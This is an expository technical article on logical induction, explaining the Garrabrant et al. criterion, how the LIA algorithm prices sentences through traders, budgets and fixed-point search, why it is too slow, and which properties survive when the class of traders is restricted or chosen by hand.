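# Restricted, approximate and implemented versions of logical induction

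## What a logical inductor is and why the published algorithm is too slow

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical and logical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California.

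Logical induction addresses an old problem with probability theory, which handles uncertainty about the world, such as whether a coin came up heads, but leaves no room for uncertainty about logic. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then the conditional "if 1 + 1 = 2, then the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is also true, and the laws of probability forbid giving a consequence less probability than its premise. A reasoner who obeys those laws perfectly must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Somebody who has not computed the digit would do better to give that claim a probability of 10 percent. Ten years after the original paper, *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) still presents logical induction as one answer to this problem. For instance, a program may need graded confidence about what another program will do before it can prove anything either way.

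The 2016 paper defines the logical induction criterion, a condition on how probabilities may change over time, and gives an algorithm, LIA, that provably meets it. LIA is computable but far too slow to be useful, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare their method with Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal for predicting sequences, whose basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones has since become common in machine learning.

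### Shares, plausible worlds and traders

The method treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence φ of a formal language has a share, worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. At each step $n$ of the computation, called a "day", a price list $P_n$ gives every sentence's share a price between 0 and 1 dollar, at which a trader may buy or sell. A price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75 percent.

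Information about what is true comes from a deductive process, a procedure that reveals a finite set of proved sentences $D_n$ by day $n$ and never takes any back. In the standard example, $D_n$ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters. A plausible world on day $n$ is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in $D_n$ true. This is a weak test because propositional logic treats a sentence beginning "for every number" as an opaque unit, so a world can stay plausible for a long time even though a longer proof would rule it out.

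Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of how these parts work together. A trader buys ten shares each of two sentences, A at 20 cents and B at 30 cents, for a total of 5 dollars. On the first day, all four combinations of truth values are plausible. If both sentences are true, the shares are worth 20 dollars and the trader gains 15. If exactly one is true, the trader gains 5 dollars, and if neither is, it loses 5. Suppose the deductive process then reveals the sentence "A or B". That rules out the combination in which both are false, so the trader is at least 5 dollars up in every remaining world, even if the deductive process never settles which sentence is true. If the prices stay at 20 and 30 cents, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and gain at least 5 dollars each time, without ever risking more than the first 5.

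A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. A trading strategy is a continuous function that takes the price history, including today's prices, and returns the number of shares of each sentence to buy, with negative numbers for sales. The paper builds these functions from prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and division by numbers no smaller than 1. The trader outputs the whole function rather than a fixed order because LIA has yet to set today's prices, and it will do so based on what the trader would do at each possible price.

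This circularity can be resolved because trading strategies must be continuous in the prices. Consider a sentence χ that is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought χ at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would profit whatever the price. A continuous strategy cannot jump from buying to selling, so between a price at which it buys and a price at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

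What remains is to say when a trader has beaten the prices. Write $T_i(P)$ for the trade that a trader makes on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives, and $W(\cdot)$ for the value of some holdings in a world $W$. The trader exploits the prices if the set of values

$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(P)\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its possible losses stay within some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit.

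The gains need only be possible, not certain. Suppose that neither φ nor its negation has a proof, and that the price of φ sinks towards zero. A trader can buy one share when the price reaches 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on, and it spends less than 1 dollar in all. A world in which φ is true always remains plausible, and in that world each share is worth 1 dollar, so the value of the trader's holdings grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the prices, even though nobody will ever prove φ and the shares will never pay out.

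### The criterion and what follows from it

A computable sequence of price lists satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Such a sequence is a logical inductor. A trader is efficiently computable if some program produces its strategy for day $n$ in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in $n$.

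The logical induction criterion is adapted from the Dutch book arguments that Ramsey and de Finetti used to support ordinary probability theory. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it, and a reasoner passes the classical test of rationality if nobody can make one against it. Only a logically omniscient reasoner can pass, because a bookmaker who knows any logical fact the reasoner lacks can guarantee a win. The logical induction criterion relaxes this test by considering only bettors whose strategies a computer can produce quickly, and by ruling out only unlimited winnings.

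Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long list of properties from this one condition. The best way to judge later versions of the method is by how many of the following five properties they keep.

- Convergence: the price of each sentence settles towards a limit.
- Coherence in the limit: the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one.
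- Learning provable patterns ahead of proof (the paper's name is "provability induction"): if a program can quickly write out a sequence of sentences that are all provable, the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ tends to 1, however long the proofs are.
- Calibration: in a quickly generated sequence of sentences that the theory can decide, about 80 percent of those priced near 80 cents turn out true, provided that this frequency settles down at all.
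- Self-trust: given that the price of a sentence on a chosen later day will exceed $p$, the probability that today's prices assign to the sentence is, in the long run, at least about $p$.

Provability induction means that a logical inductor can learn to assign high prices to provable claims before their proofs can be found. Suppose a program takes an enormous time to run and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The $n$th claim, that the output on input $n$ is one of these three numbers, can be proved by running the program. As $n$ grows, the inductor's price for the $n$th claim on day $n$ approaches 1 dollar, and day $n$ may come long before the run on input $n$ could finish.

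Each proof assumes that the prices lack the property, describes a trader that profits from this, and concludes that the prices do not come from a logical inductor. For provability induction, the trader waits until the price of the current sentence is below $1-\varepsilon$, buys a share, holds it until the deductive process reveals the proof, and starts again. If the price kept falling below $1-\varepsilon$, this trader would earn at least $\varepsilon$ each time while never risking more than 1 dollar.

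The trader in the convergence proof buys a sentence when its price is low and sells when its price is high. It keeps a record of its holdings and never owns more than one share, which limits its possible losses. A trader that bought ten shares before selling, then a hundred, then a thousand, would profit on every round, but its possible losses would be unlimited, so it would not count as exploiting the market. If someone shrinks the set of permitted traders, a property is sure to survive only if the trader in its proof is still in the set.

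These guarantees all concern the long run, and none sets a day by which the prices must be good. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices on finitely many days are changed arbitrarily, so the prices could be nonsense for the first million days.

A logical inductor does not become certain of a true universal statement as its confirming instances accumulate, though this would be a desirable property. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can approach beliefs that combine this kind of generalisation with open-mindedness about unproved sentences and a weak form of coherence, both of which a logical inductor has. The difficulty seems general. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that various natural ways of assigning probabilities to sentences of arithmetic lead to values that no arithmetical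 formula defines, and therefore no program computes, and that the most natural weakening yields values that a formula can define but a program still cannot compute. Logical induction is a compromise in which a program can compute each day's price list but not the limit that the lists approach. A computable limit would separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

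### How LIA sets its prices

LIA has to produce price lists that none of the infinitely many efficiently computable traders can exploit. It uses three subroutines. Budgeter caps each trader's losses, TradingFirm sums all the capped traders into one supertrader, and MarketMaker finds prices at which the supertrader can gain almost nothing.

LIA first needs a list of the traders. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the paper uses the standard trick of listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial. To get trader $k$'s strategy for day $n$, LIA runs the $k$th program for as many steps as the $k$th polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, the trader makes no trades that day. This ensures that every trader on the list runs in polynomial time and that the list includes every efficiently computable trader. Trader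 $k$ stays inactive until day $k$, so only finitely many traders take part on any day.

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of $b$ dollars. If on some earlier day the trader was already down by $b$ dollars or more in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter shuts it off for good. Otherwise it multiplies today's strategy $T_n$ by the factor

$$\inf_{W \text{ plausible on day } n}\; \frac{1}{\max\!\left(1,\; \dfrac{-W(T_n)}{\,b + W\big(\sum_{i\le n-1} T_i\big)}\right)} .$$

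The denominator of the inner fraction is the money the trader has left in world $W$, and the numerator is what today's trade would lose there. With a budget of 5 dollars, a trader that is 3 dollars down in some world has 2 dollars left in it. If today's trade could lose 8 dollars in that world, Budgeter scales the whole trade down to a quarter, or further if another world requires a smaller trade. The scaled trader never loses more than $b$ in any plausible world. Budgeter does not change a trader whose losses would have stayed below $b$ anyway. This matters because an exploiting trader has limited losses by definition, so Budgeter leaves it unchanged for some whole number $b$.

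LIA does not know which budget suits which trader, so it uses them all. The supertrader's strategy on day $n$ is

$$\sum_{k\ge 1}\sum_{b\ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\cdot \text{Budgeter}(b,\ \text{trader } k).$$

The weights keep the total risk small. The copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ can lose at most $b$ dollars, which the weight reduces to $b\cdot 2^{-k-b}$, and these amounts add up to 2 dollars over all $k$ and $b$. LIA can write the weighted sum of the copies in finite form because only the first $n$ traders are active on day $n$, and budgets above a certain size make no difference, so their terms merge into one.

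If some trader exploits the prices, so does the supertrader. This is because one budgeted copy of that trader has unlimited possible gains, the supertrader receives a fixed fraction $2^{-k-b}$ of them, and all the other copies together can lose it at most 2 dollars.

MarketMaker now faces a single trader and takes that trader's strategy for the day as input. It searches for prices at which the strategy makes at most a tiny profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed point theorem shows that such prices exist. The proof adjusts a price list by adding to each sentence's price the number of shares the strategy would buy at those prices, subtracting the number it would sell, and cutting off the result at 0 and 1. This adjustment is a continuous map from a cube to itself, so by the theorem it leaves some price list unchanged. At those prices, the strategy can be buying a sentence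 only if its price is already 1 dollar, and selling only if its price is already 0, so neither trade can make a profit in any world.

The fixed point may involve irrational prices, and Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a way to find it. MarketMaker therefore tries all finite lists of rational prices in turn until it finds one where the supertrader's best possible gain is within the tolerance for day $n$, which is $2^{-n}$ dollars. Suppose the supertrader trades in a single sentence, buying one share at any price up to 70 cents and linearly less above that, down to nothing at 80 cents. On day 3 the tolerance is 12.5 cents, and a price of 75 cents is just high enough, since the supertrader then buys half a share with a possible profit of 25 cents per share. By day 10 the tolerance is below a tenth of a cent, and the price has to be at least about 79.95 cents.

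The supertrader gains at most $\tfrac12$ dollar on day 1, $\tfrac14$ on day 2, and so on, for a total of at most 1 dollar in any world, so it does not exploit the prices. If any efficiently computable trader exploited them, the supertrader would too. Therefore no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices, which proves that LIA produces a logical inductor.

The same inequalities give a large upper bound on what one trader can win. If the supertrader gains at most 1 dollar and its other components lose at most 2, then the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ can gain at most $3\cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For the twentieth trader on the list with a budget of 10 dollars, this is about 3.2 billion dollars. The criterion allows gains of this size because they are finite.

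This construction also makes it hard to see why a particular price moves when it does. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that the updating mechanism is not very transparent and leaves open the possibility of a more principled account.

### Where the cost arises

The list of traders makes LIA slow in two ways. First, LIA must run each active program for as long as its polynomial allows, and the polynomials have no size limit. If the second program on the list is paired with $n^{1000}$, it may take $2^{1000}$ steps on the day it becomes active. Second, a useful trader may not become active for a very long time. If the list is ordered by length, roughly $2^{1000}$ shorter programs may come before a trader whose program is 1,000 bits long. When that trader does become active, its weight is so small that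 it can move prices only after winning an astronomical amount.

The algorithm must also search for prices. For a strategy that reacts to prices at a moderate rate, a grid fine enough to contain an acceptable list on day $n$ needs steps of roughly $2^{-n}$, because the tolerance halves each day. Each new sentence adds a dimension to the grid, so with ten sentences on day 10 it has about $10^{30}$ points.

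The algorithm also has to consider many worlds, which multiplies the running time further. To test a single candidate price list, MarketMaker computes the supertrader's gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences it trades in, which is $2^m$ assignments for $m$ sentences. Budgeter must also find out which assignments are plausible, meaning that they fit with everything in $D_n$. Checking this is an instance of the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases, and Budgeter repeats the work for each trader and budget. Because the scaling factor depends on today's prices, Budgeter has to write it into the strategy as a formula with a term for every plausible world, and MarketMaker then evaluates that formula at every point of its search.

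Users also cannot direct LIA's computation toward sentences relevant to a particular question, even if they are interested only in, say, Goldbach's conjecture.

Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for LIA's runtime. They call it underspecified because it depends heavily on the order in which an implementation lists the traders and the rational numbers, and the paper fixes neither order. Elsewhere they describe the runtime as "abysmal". They optimised the definitions for clear proofs. They expect some trade-off between the time spent on each day's prices and the number of days the prices need to converge, but leave its exact form as an open problem.

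Proposition 5.5.1 of the paper shows that no program can compute how many days are enough for a logical inductor to become confident in each provable sentence. More precisely, no program can compute a function $f$ such that, for every provable φ and every margin ε, the price of φ stays above $1-\varepsilon$ on all days after day $f(\varphi,\varepsilon)$. This applies to every logical inductor, whatever algorithm produces it, as long as the underlying theory is strong enough to describe computations.

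The proof turns a computable deadline into a program that decides which sentences are provable. Given a sentence φ, the program runs two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a missed deadline, meaning a whole number $b$ and a day $n$ later than $f(\varphi, 1/b)$ on which the price of φ is still $1-1/b$ or lower. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and no deadline is ever missed. If φ is not provable, its price tends to a limit below 1. (The paper calls this property non-dogmatism; the trader with the ever cheaper shares shows why it holds at the other end, near 0.) For a large enough $b$, the price then stays under $1-1/b$ from some day on, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches therefore always ends and gives the right answer. But no program can decide provability in such a theory. If the theory proves only true statements about numbers,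 such a program would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, since φ could be the sentence "this program halts".

The argument requires only that prices are computable, that they converge to 1 for provable sentences, and that they converge to a limit below 1 for all others. Any method with these properties faces the same obstacle, however fast it runs each day. The proposition does not rule out a computable deadline for some narrower family of sentences, or for a method that lacks one of these properties.

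### Three meanings of "approximation"

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that designers of practical systems would one day relate their heuristics to logical induction, much as users of variational methods relate theirs to exact Bayesian inference. Researchers have since proposed many smaller or faster versions of LIA and often call them all approximations, though these versions relate to the original in three quite different ways.

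A method may meet a weaker criterion exactly. This criterion usually requires that no trader in some smaller class can exploit the prices, instead of ruling out exploitation by every polynomial-time trader. The 2016 paper mentions this option when it notes that stricter notions of efficiency would give "dumber" inductors with better runtimes. The method loses the properties whose proofs need a trader outside the smaller class. A program that faithfully runs LIA's subroutines on a few hand-written traders also belongs in this category, since it cannot be exploited by those traders but has no guarantee against others.

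A logical inductor in the original sense also meets the criterion for every smaller class of traders, but the converse does not hold in general. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that an inductor meeting a weaker criterion can still be used to meet a stronger one, after a long delay. If we read an ordinary logical inductor's prices only on the days numbered $2^{2^n}$, the resulting sequence withstands even traders that run in exponential time, because by day $2^{2^n}$ a polynomial amount of time has outgrown any amount that is exponential in $n$.

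Alternatively, a method may meet the original criterion up to a stated error. The traders stay the same, and a theorem bounds how far the prices can fall short. In LIA, MarketMaker lets the supertrader gain a little every day, but the daily amounts shrink so fast that they add up to 1 dollar, so the criterion holds exactly. If the tolerance were instead fixed at ε dollars a day, finding prices would be much easier on late days, but the supertrader could gain up to $\varepsilon n$ dollars by day $n$, and the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ could gain up to $2^{k+b}(\varepsilon n + 2)$. This bound grows without limit as $n$ increases, so it no longer proves that no trader exploits the prices. It only limits how fast a trader can gain. Whether that limit is useful depends on the size of the constants, so a claim of this kind has to state them.

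The loosest relation to LIA is imitation, in which a system shares features with LIA but nobody has proved a theorem about it. For example, the system may have many small strategies that compete to correct a common set of probabilities and gain influence when they succeed. The case for such a system rests on analogy and experiments. But a logical inductor may misprice everything for any finite number of days, so no finite record of prices, good or bad, can show whether a system satisfies the criterion. An experiment can still measure how much a particular trader wins from the system's prices over a particular period.

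## Limiting which traders the prices must withstand

LIA's prices have to withstand every trader that runs in polynomial time, and one way to reduce the computation is to require less of the prices. Near the end of the 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest several smaller or differently built trader classes, describing each in a few sentences and proving nothing about them. They think the method would still pool what many traders know by letting each one bet against the combined prices, but the prices would have fewer good properties. To find out which properties would remain, we have to check what each trader in the proofs needs to do.

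### The proposals in the 2016 paper

The simplest change is to admit only linear-time traders, whose programs take at most $c\cdot n$ steps on day $n$ for some constant $c$. LIA can list them as before, pairing each program with a constant instead of a polynomial. If the $k$th pair has a constant no larger than $k$, running all the active traders on day $n$ takes at most about $n^3/2$ steps, whereas a single trader early on the original list could take $2^{1000}$ steps. A trader with a 1,000-bit program still becomes active only after about $2^{1000}$ shorter ones, and the search for prices is just as slow.

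The argument in *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* also covers the limit to linear-time traders. On day $2^n$ a linear-time trader may take some multiple of $2^n$ steps, which eventually exceeds any polynomial in $n$. It can therefore imitate any polynomial-time trader by trading only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. So if no linear-time trader exploits the prices, the prices on those days form a logical inductor in the full sense, relative to what the deductive process has revealed by then. The delay is severe. Day 20 of that logical inductor is day 1,048,576 of the linear-limit method. Day 21 comes about a million days later, and in between the prices are only guaranteed to withstand linear-time traders.

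Another suggestion restricts how traders may respond to prices. The original definition lets the number of shares traded be any function of the prices built with addition, multiplication, maxima and a safe form of division. The suggestion is to allow only continuous piecewise-linear functions, whose graphs consist of flat pieces joined at the edges. The main traders can be adapted to this restriction. For example, the convergence trader multiplies the room left in its holdings by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how low the price is, and this product is not piecewise linear. It can instead take the smaller of the two quantities, which is piecewise linear and keeps its holdings between zero and one share.

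Even if every trader were piecewise linear, the supertrader would not be, because Budgeter scales each strategy by a factor that contains a division and depends on today's prices. Making the price search easier would also require a different way to cap losses.

Another proposal hides the prices from the traders and lets them ask for random truth values instead. If φ costs 30 cents, the answer to a question about φ is "true" with probability 30 percent. A trader can still profit on average from a difference in price between φ and "not not φ", which must have the same truth value, by asking about each sentence once. If only "not not φ" comes out true, it buys a share of φ and sells a share of "not not φ". If only φ comes out true, it does the reverse, and otherwise it does nothing. With prices $p$ for φ and $q$ for "not not φ", it buys φ with probability $q(1-p)$ and sells it with probability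 $p(1-q)$. On average it buys $q-p$ shares of φ and makes $(q-p)^2$ dollars, the same as a trader that reads both prices and trades in proportion to the difference.

This version needs no separate continuity requirement, because the probability of any particular trade is a polynomial, and therefore continuous, function of the prices. But the outcome is now partly random, so the criterion must change to require that, with probability 1, no trader in the class exploits the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues do not show that any algorithm can meet this criterion.

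Their last proposal is the closest to a working program. It would collect a number of constant- and linear-time traders for some limited domain of reasoning, then use a standard approximation method such as gradient descent to find roughly stable prices. They wrote that whether the result would learn to respect logical patterns remained to be tested empirically. A finite collection of this kind does allow a guarantee with small numbers in it, which LIA lacks.

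### What a finite class guarantees

Give trader $i$ a weight $w_i$ and a budget of $b_i$ dollars, and let Budgeter cap its losses as in LIA. Write $G_i$ for what the capped trader has gained by day $n$ in some world that is plausible on that day. The supertrader has then gained the weighted sum of all the $G_j$, and MarketMaker's daily tolerances add up to at most 1 dollar. Since no capped trader can lose more than its budget,

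$$\sum_j w_j G_j \le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_j \ge -b_j \text{ for every } j .$$

Trader $i$ does best when all the others lose everything they have. Putting in those losses and solving for $G_i$ gives

$$G_i \;\le\; \frac{1+\sum_{j\ne i} w_j b_j}{w_i}.$$

With ten traders, each with a weight of 0.1 and a budget of 1 dollar, the top of the fraction is $1 + 9\times 0.1 = 1.9$, so no trader can gain more than 19 dollars, however long the market runs. Of these, 10 dollars can come from the tolerance and 9 from the other traders' losses. In LIA, the corresponding bound for the tenth trader on the list, also with a budget of 1 dollar, is 6,144 dollars.

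A limit on a trader's winnings also limits how many days prices can be wrong by a given amount. Suppose one of the ten traders buys one share per day of a sentence that the deductive process has already revealed. Each share is worth 1 dollar in every plausible world, so the trader gains at least 10 cents on any day when the price is 90 cents or less. It can gain at most 19 dollars in total, so there are at most 190 such days. By the same calculation, the price is 50 cents or less on at most 38 days, and 99 cents or less on at most 1,900.

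The bound limits the number of bad days but not when they occur, so one could still come after a million good ones. On a day when the price is 90 cents or less, this trader adds at least 1 cent to the supertrader's gain (10 cents times its weight of 0.1). From day 7 on, the tolerance is below 1 cent, so MarketMaker can accept such a price only if the other traders together lose money that day in every plausible world. Once they have no money left to lose, the price has to stay above 90 cents.

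LIA runs every trader with every whole-number budget, but here each trader has just one, and if that budget is too small, the trader may still be able to exploit the prices. In the earlier example, one trader risks 5 dollars on shares of A and B. If its budget is 1 dollar, Budgeter cuts its first purchase to a fifth. The next day Budgeter shuts it off for good, because the full purchase would have put it 5 dollars down in a world that was plausible at the time. The bound of 19 dollars holds for this capped copy, but the original trader could still exploit the prices. A budget of 6 dollars prevents this but raises the maximum gain of each of the other nine traders from 19 dollars to 24.

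Weights involve a similar trade-off. If all budgets are 1 dollar and the weights add up to 1, the bound simplifies to $2/w_i - 1$ dollars. A designer who gives one of ten traders half of the total weight lowers its limit to 3 dollars, but if the other nine share the rest equally, each can gain up to 35 dollars.

The guarantees depend on which traders are in the class, and much less on how MarketMaker finds its prices. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* shows that if a set of traders cannot exploit some sequence of prices, then those prices can be described as the outcome of a market in which the traders take part. The proof adds one more trader, which takes the other side of everybody's bets. Its losses are bounded because the other traders' combined gains are bounded. This works even for infinitely many traders, provided that their budgets have a finite total.

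### Matching traders to properties

Nothing corrects the price of a sentence that no trader in the class trades. MarketMaker gives a price above 0 only to sentences that appear in the supertrader's strategy. If no trader trades "2 + 2 = 4", its price stays at 0 even after the deductive process has revealed it.

Coherence in the limit only requires the prices to withstand the traders that need the least computation, and the proof uses four kinds. The first buys a share of a sentence every day once the sentence is proved, and the second sells a share every day once the sentence is refuted. The other two trade on pairs of sentences that cannot both be true, for which the price of "φ or ψ" should be the sum of their prices. If φ costs 30 cents, ψ costs 40 and "φ or ψ" costs only 60, the third trader buys "φ or ψ" and sells the other two, making 10 cents in every plausible world. When "φ or ψ"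 is too expensive, the fourth makes the opposite trade. All four can write down their strategy for day $n$ in $O(\log n)$ time, which is proportional to the number of digits in $n$, because they place the same order every day and only the day number changes.

Each of these traders has a starting day built into its program, and by that day the proof must be available and the mispricing must have begun. The class of all linear-time traders includes one with the right starting day, but someone choosing ten traders by hand does not know that day. A trader that starts too early buys shares that are still worthless in some plausible worlds, and at 50 cents a share it uses up a 1-dollar budget in two days. A practical program can avoid this problem by letting the trader check whether the deductive process has revealed φ.

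The proof in the 2016 paper first assumes that prices converge and then shows that the limits are coherent. These easily computed traders can establish part of that result without assuming convergence. The trader that buys a proved sentence gains, in total, the sum of the daily gaps between the price and 1 dollar. If that sum is finite, the gaps must shrink to zero, so the price tends to 1. For pairs of sentences, a trader can make its order proportional to the gap. When "φ or ψ" is underpriced by 10 cents, it trades a tenth of a share and gains 1 cent, and in general it gains the square of the gap. If the total gain is finite, these gaps must also shrink to zero, even if the three prices keep moving.

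For a sentence that is never proved or refuted, only the convergence trader makes the price settle. It buys when the price is below one threshold and sells when the price is above a second, higher one. Between the two, its position depends on which threshold the price crossed last, so it needs a record of the past. But in the paper's set-up, a trader writes each day's strategy from scratch as a function of all prices so far. On day $n$ the convergence trader has to write out $3n+2$ definitions, most of which mention day numbers, so the total length is roughly $n\log n$. As written, it therefore slightly exceeds a strict linear limit, though it would meet the limit on a machine that can write a whole day number in one step.

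When traders are limited to linear time, the readings on days 2, 4, 8 and so on converge, but this doesn't establish that prices converge when the days between them are included. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* notes that a price sequence may fail to converge even though sparse readings of it form a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues do not discuss whether a more efficient linear-time trader could force the prices to converge across all days.

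A trader that remembers only yesterday's price gets part of the way. Let it buy as many shares as the price has fallen since yesterday, in dollars, and sell when the price has risen. If $p_i$ is the price on day $i$, the cash it has taken in by day $n$ is

$$\sum_{i=2}^{n}(p_i-p_{i-1})\,p_i \;=\; \tfrac12\left(p_n^2-p_1^2\right)+\tfrac12\sum_{i=2}^{n}(p_i-p_{i-1})^2 .$$

This trader is never more than 50 cents down, counting the shares it holds or owes, and it earns half the square of every price change. It needs only $O(\log n)$ time. In the class of ten traders, the limit of 19 dollars means the squared changes add up to at most 39, so the price can move by 20 cents or more on at most 975 days.

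This trader cannot exploit a price that drifts slowly enough. A price can swing between 40 and 60 cents forever while moving by at most $1/n$ dollars on day $n$, because the steps $1/n$ add up to infinity. The squares of these steps add up to less than 1.65, so the trader's winnings stay small. The convergence trader in the paper does exploit such prices because it profits from each full swing, however long the swing takes.

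The table shows how much time each trader needs to write its strategy for day $n$ in the form used in the proofs. The figure for convergence is the estimate above, and the others come from the 2016 paper.

| Property | What the trader does | Writing time on day $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Price tends to 1 if proved, 0 if refuted | Buys or sells one share a day | $O(\log n)$ |
| Prices of exclusive sentences add up | Trades "φ or ψ" against φ and ψ | $O(\log n)$ |
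| Convergence | Buys low, sells high, holds at most one share | about $n\log n$ |
| Price stays away from 0 unless refuted | Buys ever cheaper shares | $O(n^3\log n)$ |
| Learning ahead of proof | Buys underpriced claims and waits for proofs | polynomial; $O(n^2)$ to check one old purchase |

If the trader used to prove a property is too slow for the restricted class, that proof fails, but the property may still hold. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their traders to keep the proofs easy, and they say that cleverer ones could exploit the same mistakes faster. Much of the time needed to write out trades also comes from the rule that a trader starts from scratch each day. A program that stores the convergence trader's holdings as a number needs only a few steps a day to update it. Limiting traders to linear time therefore gives up less in a real program than in the paper's formal set-up, though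 a theorem for the stored-number version would need its own definitions and proof.

### Learning ahead of proof and self-trust

Learning ahead of proof depends on traders that each follow one pattern. In the earlier example of the slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, one of the ten traders could follow the claims about the program's output on inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. The trader buys only at 90 cents or less and never has more than one share awaiting proof. Each share earns it at least 10 cents once the claim is proved, so it can collect on at most 190 shares.

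This limits the number of shares, but the number of days with low prices can be much larger. While the trader waits for the proof about input 50, its limit of one unproved share prevents it from buying the claims about inputs 51 and 52, so those can be underpriced without any trader in the class exploiting the prices. If the proof takes a million days, the low prices can last that long too. The trader needs this limit because its possible losses would otherwise be unbounded.

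This trader has a margin of 10 cents, so it never buys above 90 cents and does nothing to raise the price further. Raising the price to 99 cents requires another trader with a margin of 1 cent, and a different sequence of claims requires yet another trader. The full theorem covers every such sequence and every margin, so its proof uses infinitely many traders.

When the class contains all linear-time traders, the difficulty is keeping track of earlier claims. The trader in the proof can easily write the $n$th claim about the slow program by inserting $n into a fixed sentence. But before each purchase, it has to find out which of its old claims the deductive process has settled, and a single check can take on the order of $n^2$ steps. More generally, looping over all past days turns a linear-time task into a quadratic one, while a polynomial-time task stays polynomial. Garrabrant and colleagues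 chose polynomial time for conveniences of this kind.

The limit on traders' running time also affects how far ahead an inductor can learn. If a program can write the $n$th sentence of a sequence in polynomial time, it can also write sentence $n^2$ or $10n^3+3$ in polynomial time. An ordinary logical inductor therefore learns the pattern at all of these rates. Under a linear limit, a sequence whose $n$th sentence takes $n$ steps to write can be sped up to two or ten sentences a day, but not to $n^2$ sentences by day $n$.

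The prices on days 2, 4, 8 and so on still show a weaker form of learning ahead of proof, in that the price of the $n$th claim on day $2^n$ tends to 1. In the standard example, though, by day $2^n$ the deductive process has revealed every theorem with a proof of up to $2^n$ characters, so the prices are ahead of it only for claims whose shortest proof is longer than that.

Self-trust has further requirements because it concerns sentences about the method's own future prices. The language must be able to describe the pricing program, and the deductive process must eventually run that program and report the result. A trader needs little computation to state such a sentence, because it only has to write down the program and the day, not compute the price. But a program restricted to, say, identities between sums and products has no sentences about prices, so self-trust cannot be expressed there.

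If the language is rich enough, a trader could enforce self-trust roughly as follows. Let C be the sentence that the price of φ will be above 70 cents on a chosen later day, and suppose C costs 50 cents today. Given C, φ should have a probability of at least 70 percent, so "φ and C" should cost at least 35 cents. If it costs only 30, the trader buys one share of it and sells 0.7 of a share of C for 35 cents, which leaves 5 cents. If the later price is 70 cents or less, C is false, both positions are worth nothing, and the trader keeps the 5 cents. If the later price is above 70 cents, the trader sells a share of φ at that price, which covers the 70 cents it owes on C, and keeps at least 5 cents. A permitted version would also have to soften the sharp threshold, because strategies must be continuous.

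Prices that withstand a finite class of traders including this one have self-trust for one sequence of sentences, one delay and one threshold. This is little evidence that the later prices are any good. The trader corrects today's prices only when they fail to anticipate a revision that is predictable from those same prices, and with a small class the revised prices may reflect no more information than today's.

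### Choosing the traders by hand

One objection to hand-picking the class of traders is that the designer builds in the answers. If someone writes a trader to make the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to 1 dollar, and the prices then do so, this confirms that the program works but does not show it discovering anything. LIA is appealing partly because it finds patterns that nobody specified, although it does so by running through every possible program.

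The usual defence of limiting the traders is that every practical learner starts with a restricted set of hypotheses. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rational choice relative to such a set, which it compares to the hypotheses that a Bayesian prior allows for. Its examples include all three-layer neural networks and all 8-megabyte computer programs. This shows that restriction itself is normal. But a set of ten hand-written traders is not comparable to these examples, which are enormous and consist almost entirely of members that no designer has ever looked at.

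How well a limited class of traders works depends on whether it contains useful traders that its designer did not think of, and on how much weight they get. Finiteness by itself is not a problem. If LIA stopped adding traders after number $10^{100}$, most of the theorems about it would no longer apply, but its prices would be unchanged for the first $10^{100}$ days because trader $k$ plays no part before day $k$.

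The bound on winnings loosens as the class of traders grows. Suppose the class consists of all 1,048,576 programs of exactly 20 bits, with equal weights and a budget of 1 dollar each. Each trader can then gain up to about 2.1 million dollars, and the limit on the number of days when a proved sentence costs 90 cents or less rises from 190 to about 21 million. Unequal weights help only if the designer can guess which traders will be useful. In the discussion of *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, one participant rejects a comparison of LIA to a bot that writes out all possible strings of characters in arbitrary order, because traders with short descriptions are likely to be more useful, as Occam's razor suggests. The same participant expects efficient versions of logical induction to exist for some large natural class of problems, but concedes that nobody knows them yet. The useful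 traders in a narrow domain may well be short, but that has to be tested.

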